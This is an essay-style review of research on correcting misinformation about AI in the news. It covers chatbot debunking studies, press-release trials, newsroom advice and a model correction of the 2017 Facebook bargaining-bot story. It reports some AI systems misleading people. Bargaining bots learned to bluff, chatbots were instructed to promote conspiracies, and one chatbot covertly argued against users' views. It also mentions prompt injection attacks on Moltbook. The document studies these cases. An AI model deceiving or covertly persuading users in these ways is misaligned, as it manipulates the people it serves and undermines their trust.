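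The conversations seem to work because of the facts they present. According to *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025), the effect disappeared in an earlier experiment when researchers told the chatbot to persuade people without presenting counterevidence. This fits the finding that detailed corrections work better. As the paper's title indicates, however, people who learn from a chatbot that one claim is false don't become better at judging the next one on their own.

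A chatbot can also talk people into a false belief. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) describes four experiments in which 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers told the chatbot to argue for the theory with some people and against it with others. Average belief moved substantially in the direction the chatbot argued, and the people it misled rated it as more informative and trusted AI more afterwards. A later correction reversed the increase in belief, and telling the chatbot to provide only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies.

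A study of chatbots in ordinary use makes them less promising as a remedy for false AI news. Velez (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use in their daily lives. For one group, the chatbot quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. This had little effect on their views over eight weeks. Velez concludes that survey experiments probably overstate how persuasive chatbots are, since users can't be forced into a persuasive conversation. The same limit applies to a chatbot that corrects false stories, because it can correct one about Moltbook only for someone who mentions Moltbook.

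The other difficulty is that people may distrust the company that makes the chatbot. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment on 2,144 Americans who held misconceptions about economics. ChatGPT was less persuasive when people had first read that its training data favoured the other political party. Someone who suspects that AI companies play down the dangers of AI has at least as good a reason to doubt ChatGPT's account of a story about OpenAI. Researchers could test whether this suspicion makes corrections less persuasive by attributing the same correction to an AI company, a newspaper or a university.

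### Preventing the error at its source

Keeping an error out of the news is easier than correcting it afterwards. Sumner and colleagues found that much of the exaggeration in news about health research was already present in university press releases. In their study, releases that included a caveat about cause and effect got coverage 69% of the time, compared with 51% for those without one. The difference could just about be due to chance, but it doesn't support the fear that caveats put reporters off.

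Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019) tested this in a randomised trial, *Claims of causality in health news*. Nine British press offices sent the researchers 312 releases before publishing them. For some releases, the researchers suggested wording that matched the strength of the evidence. If a study had only observed that people who drink wine get more cancer, the release should say that wine "may" increase the risk. If the study was an experiment, the release could say that wine increases the risk. For others, the researchers suggested adding a sentence on what that kind of study can prove. Some releases got both suggestions. The control group got a harmless change of word, such as "drink" for "beverage".

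The researchers then compared 2,257 resulting news stories in two ways. In the randomised comparison, they kept every release in its assigned group, whatever the press office did with the suggestion. In the other, they grouped releases by what they contained.

| Outcome | Randomised: suggestion made / not made | By final content: present / absent |
|---|---|---|
| News headline matched the evidence | 56% / 52% | 60% / 32% |
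| Main claim in the news matched the evidence | 62% / 60% | 67% / 39% |
| News explained what the study could prove | 15% / 10% | 20% / 0% |
| Release with matching claims got coverage | 55% / 55% | 58% / 60% |
| Release with an explanatory sentence got coverage | 53% / 56% | 66% / 52% |

Of the three improvements in content, only the one in headlines was statistically significant in the randomised comparison, and it was small. The trial had trouble detecting more because the groups' releases ended up similar. Many releases were already cautious, and the press offices accepted only 35 of the 59 suggested rewordings and 66 of the 111 suggested sentences. Comparing releases by their final content shows much larger differences, but that comparison isn't randomised, so other factors could explain them. For example, offices that write careful releases may deal with more careful reporters.

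Press offices may also have changed their habits. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* reports one such change, and Adams and colleagues found more caution during their trial than in the two years before it. Neither comparison can prove that the research caused the change, because other pressures on press offices changed over the same years.

This approach would suit AI because matching a claim to its evidence doesn't always mean weakening it. When a model has produced a proof and a program has checked it, the press release should state that plainly, along with who chose the problem and what help people gave. The same rule would have kept "previously unsolved" out of Kevin Weil's post about GPT-5 but allowed Mark Sellke's accurate phrase, "listed as open". But Weil posted his claim on social media, and an executive's post may never pass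 through a press office. AI companies would also have to volunteer, as the nine press offices did, and the most careless companies are the least likely to do so.

### What newsrooms can do

Many people offer advice to reporters who cover AI. UNESCO's *Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) is a handbook for journalism teachers, with seven modules on subjects such as definitions of AI, popular myths, policy and malicious uses. It also reprints the checklist of eighteen pitfalls. CJR's *How to report better on artificial intelligence*, written by Kapoor and two journalists, suggests questions for reporters to ask. For example, if a company claims 95% accuracy, they can ask whether it tested the system on realistic cases or only on data held back from the original collection, whether a false alarm is worse than a missed case, and who outside the company has checked the claim.

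The guide illustrates why these questions matter with a tool for predicting sepsis that Epic, an American health technology company, released in 2016. Hundreds of hospitals used it without independent testing. When University of Michigan researchers tested it in 2021, it performed much worse than advertised. Reporters who had asked the CJR questions in 2016 would at least have known that nobody outside the company had tested it.

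But the guide's questions mostly help reporters catch exaggerated claims about what AI can do. Reporters also need to check claims that an AI system *can't* do something, for example by asking which model the researchers tested, how much working space it had, and whether the puzzle it was given had a solution. By asking that last question, reporters would have caught much of what went wrong with the coverage of Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking*.

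Brookings recommends wording that names the people and organisations involved. Instead of saying that "AI verifies identity", a law could specify that a particular contractor uses a face-matching program from a particular developer, with a stated threshold for a match. Newspapers could do the same. CNTI's *AI Literacy & Communication*, a review of research for newsrooms, recommends reminding readers that people build and maintain AI systems and that the systems do not think or understand as humans do. It also suggests explainers that outlets can reuse.

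Little of this advice has been through a proper test:

| Advice | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|
| Match press releases to the evidence | A randomised trial by Adams and colleagues found slightly better headlines and no loss of coverage |
| Avoid human verbs for AI | An experiment by Betty Li Hou and colleagues found no sign that the verbs change readers' views of AI, though a small effect is possible |
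| Quote people with no stake in the product | Articles that do so are less favourable to the product, but the topic may explain this |
| Question accuracy figures | Recommended by CJR from its writers' experience of reporting |
| Teach reporters how AI works | Recommended by UNESCO as part of journalism courses |

CNTI says researchers still need to study how current reporting affects public AI literacy, and it asks for experiments on how audiences react to different wording. An editor could easily test training for reporters by sending a randomly chosen half of them on a course in January and the rest in July. Between the two courses, fact-checkers who don't know who wrote each story would compare both groups' AI stories with the primary sources, counting errors that understate AI as well as errors that overstate it.

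### A model correction

Here is a possible correction of the 2017 headline "Facebook engineers panic, pull plug on AI after bots develop their own language":

Facebook retrained its bargaining bots in 2017 because people couldn't understand them. A false version of this story, in which engineers panicked and switched the bots off, is still going around. The researchers wanted bots that could bargain with people, but training rewarded the bots only for getting a good deal, not for writing good English, so they drifted into a repetitive shorthand. The team stopped some experiments, changed the training to keep the bots' English readable, and carried on with the project. The bots could only haggle over books, hats and balls, but some learned, without being programmed to, to pretend they wanted a worthless object so they could trade it away later. Some specialists worry that more capable AI systems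 could learn to mislead people, or to communicate in ways that people can't follow. The 2017 experiment doesn't show what AI can do today. This account was last checked in December 2026.

The headline states what happened and why because many people will read nothing else. It leaves out panic for the same reason, not because repeating the myth would be dangerous.

In a correction, a warning comes before the false story, so readers already know it is false when they reach it. The story then appears only once, in enough detail for someone who saw the original headline to recognise it.

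The next sentences give the true reasons why the bots drifted from English and why the researchers intervened. Readers need both, because someone who learned only that the researchers wanted readable English might still suspect that the bots had invented their shorthand to hide something. Explaining the rewards addresses that suspicion, and this kind of detail also seems to make corrections work better.

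The correction mentions that the team stopped some experiments, though this makes it a little less neat. Leaving that out would be a new factual error, and a suspicious reader who found out would have good reason to distrust the rest. For the same reason, the correction leaves out the claim that the bots had no language of their own, since Mike Lewis said that in a sense they did.

The second paragraph covers what remains worrying. It separates what the 2017 bots did from what specialists fear about later systems, because conflating the two would be another exaggeration. Given Connor Desai and Reimers' results, the text leaves out who spread the false story, though a link to the Indian fact-checkers' account would do no harm.

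The date at the end is there because people will go on finding the page for years.

### How a correction can mislead

A correction can deny too much of a story. "No, Facebook's AI did not invent its own language" would be a poor headline because it gives no cause and denies the part of the story that was roughly true.

Another common mistake is to replace a false claim about one system with a sweeping claim about all of them. *In Defence of Machine Learning* (de Saint Laurent, 2018) tried to correct media hype by listing four "myths" about AI, the first two being that AI can create and that it can learn. A reader who concluded in 2018 that AI could do neither would have been badly prepared for the next few years, when chatbots wrote stories on request and AI systems proved theorems that had defeated mathematicians. The paper also disputed the broader idea that machines as aware as people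 were close. That is a separate claim, but "it can't create" was much easier to remember.

Even good training material dates quickly. In a foreword to the UNESCO handbook, the journalism professor Charlie Beckett wrote that in practice AI "does quite boring, repetitive, simple tasks". That fairly corrected the pictures of shiny robots Beckett was describing, but a student who learned it from the handbook today would be wrong about AI agents that do a day's programming unaided. The 1946 objections to the phrase "electronic brain" also became outdated. The reusable explainers that CNTI recommends could too, and an outdated explainer would put the same mistake into every article that uses it.

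Corrections can avoid becoming outdated by naming the system and the date, as in "In October 2025, GPT-5 found published solutions to ten problems listed as open, but did not solve them itself."

An accurate correction can still leave people too relaxed about AI risk. Readers who learn that people were behind many of Moltbook's most alarming posts may conclude that the whole episode was a joke, so the correction should also mention the site's exposed database and the prompt injection attacks.

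### Testing a correction properly

Researchers who only ask whether people still believe the myth won't notice any of these failures. Suppose that they test two corrections of the Facebook story. One calls the bots' language a harmless glitch, and the other is the model correction above. People rate two statements from 0 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true) and also rate their worry about AI. These figures are invented:

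| | Before | After "harmless glitch" | After model correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The engineers panicked" (false) | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| "Some of the bots learned to bluff" (true) | 50 | 20 | 65 |
| Discernment gap | −10 | −10 | +35 |
| Worry about AI | 55 | 45 | 55 |

The two corrections reduced belief in the myth equally well. The "harmless glitch" version was better at calming people, but it lowered belief in both the true statement and the false one by 30 points, so its readers were no better at telling them apart. Only the model correction made people better informed, and it did not change how worried they were.

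A change in worry therefore doesn't show by itself whether a correction succeeded. Worry that rested on the false claim should fall once a person understands the truth, but it might reasonably rise in someone who had never heard about the bluffing. Greater confidence doesn't show that people's beliefs are more accurate either. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, people who raised their estimates of the danger more also tended to become more confident in them (a correlation of 0.29), but nobody can yet check whether the new estimates were better.

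A full trial would randomly assign people to read an unrelated article, the false story alone, the false story with a bare denial, or the false story with the model correction. If the model correction works about as well as the average correction of science stories (*d* = 0.39), around 100 people per group would be enough to show that it works better than no correction. Showing that it works better than a bare denial could take about 1,600 people per group if supplying the cause adds only 0.1 standard deviations to the effect.

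Researchers would also need to question people again later, since a correction that wears off in a week is of limited use. *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025), which compared chatbot conversations with textbook reading as ways to correct misconceptions in education, offers a sensible timetable. It repeated the same 16 questions after ten days, when 359 people answered, and after two months, when 326 did. By the two-month mark, 20% of the people who had chatted with the bot about something neutral had dropped out, compared with 8% of those who had read the textbook. If the people who leave one group differ from those who leave another, the groups are no longer comparable, so researchers should plan for dropouts and check who has left. In a trial of AI news, they should also ask people whether they have seen any new stories about bots, true or false, since one may well appear within two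 months.
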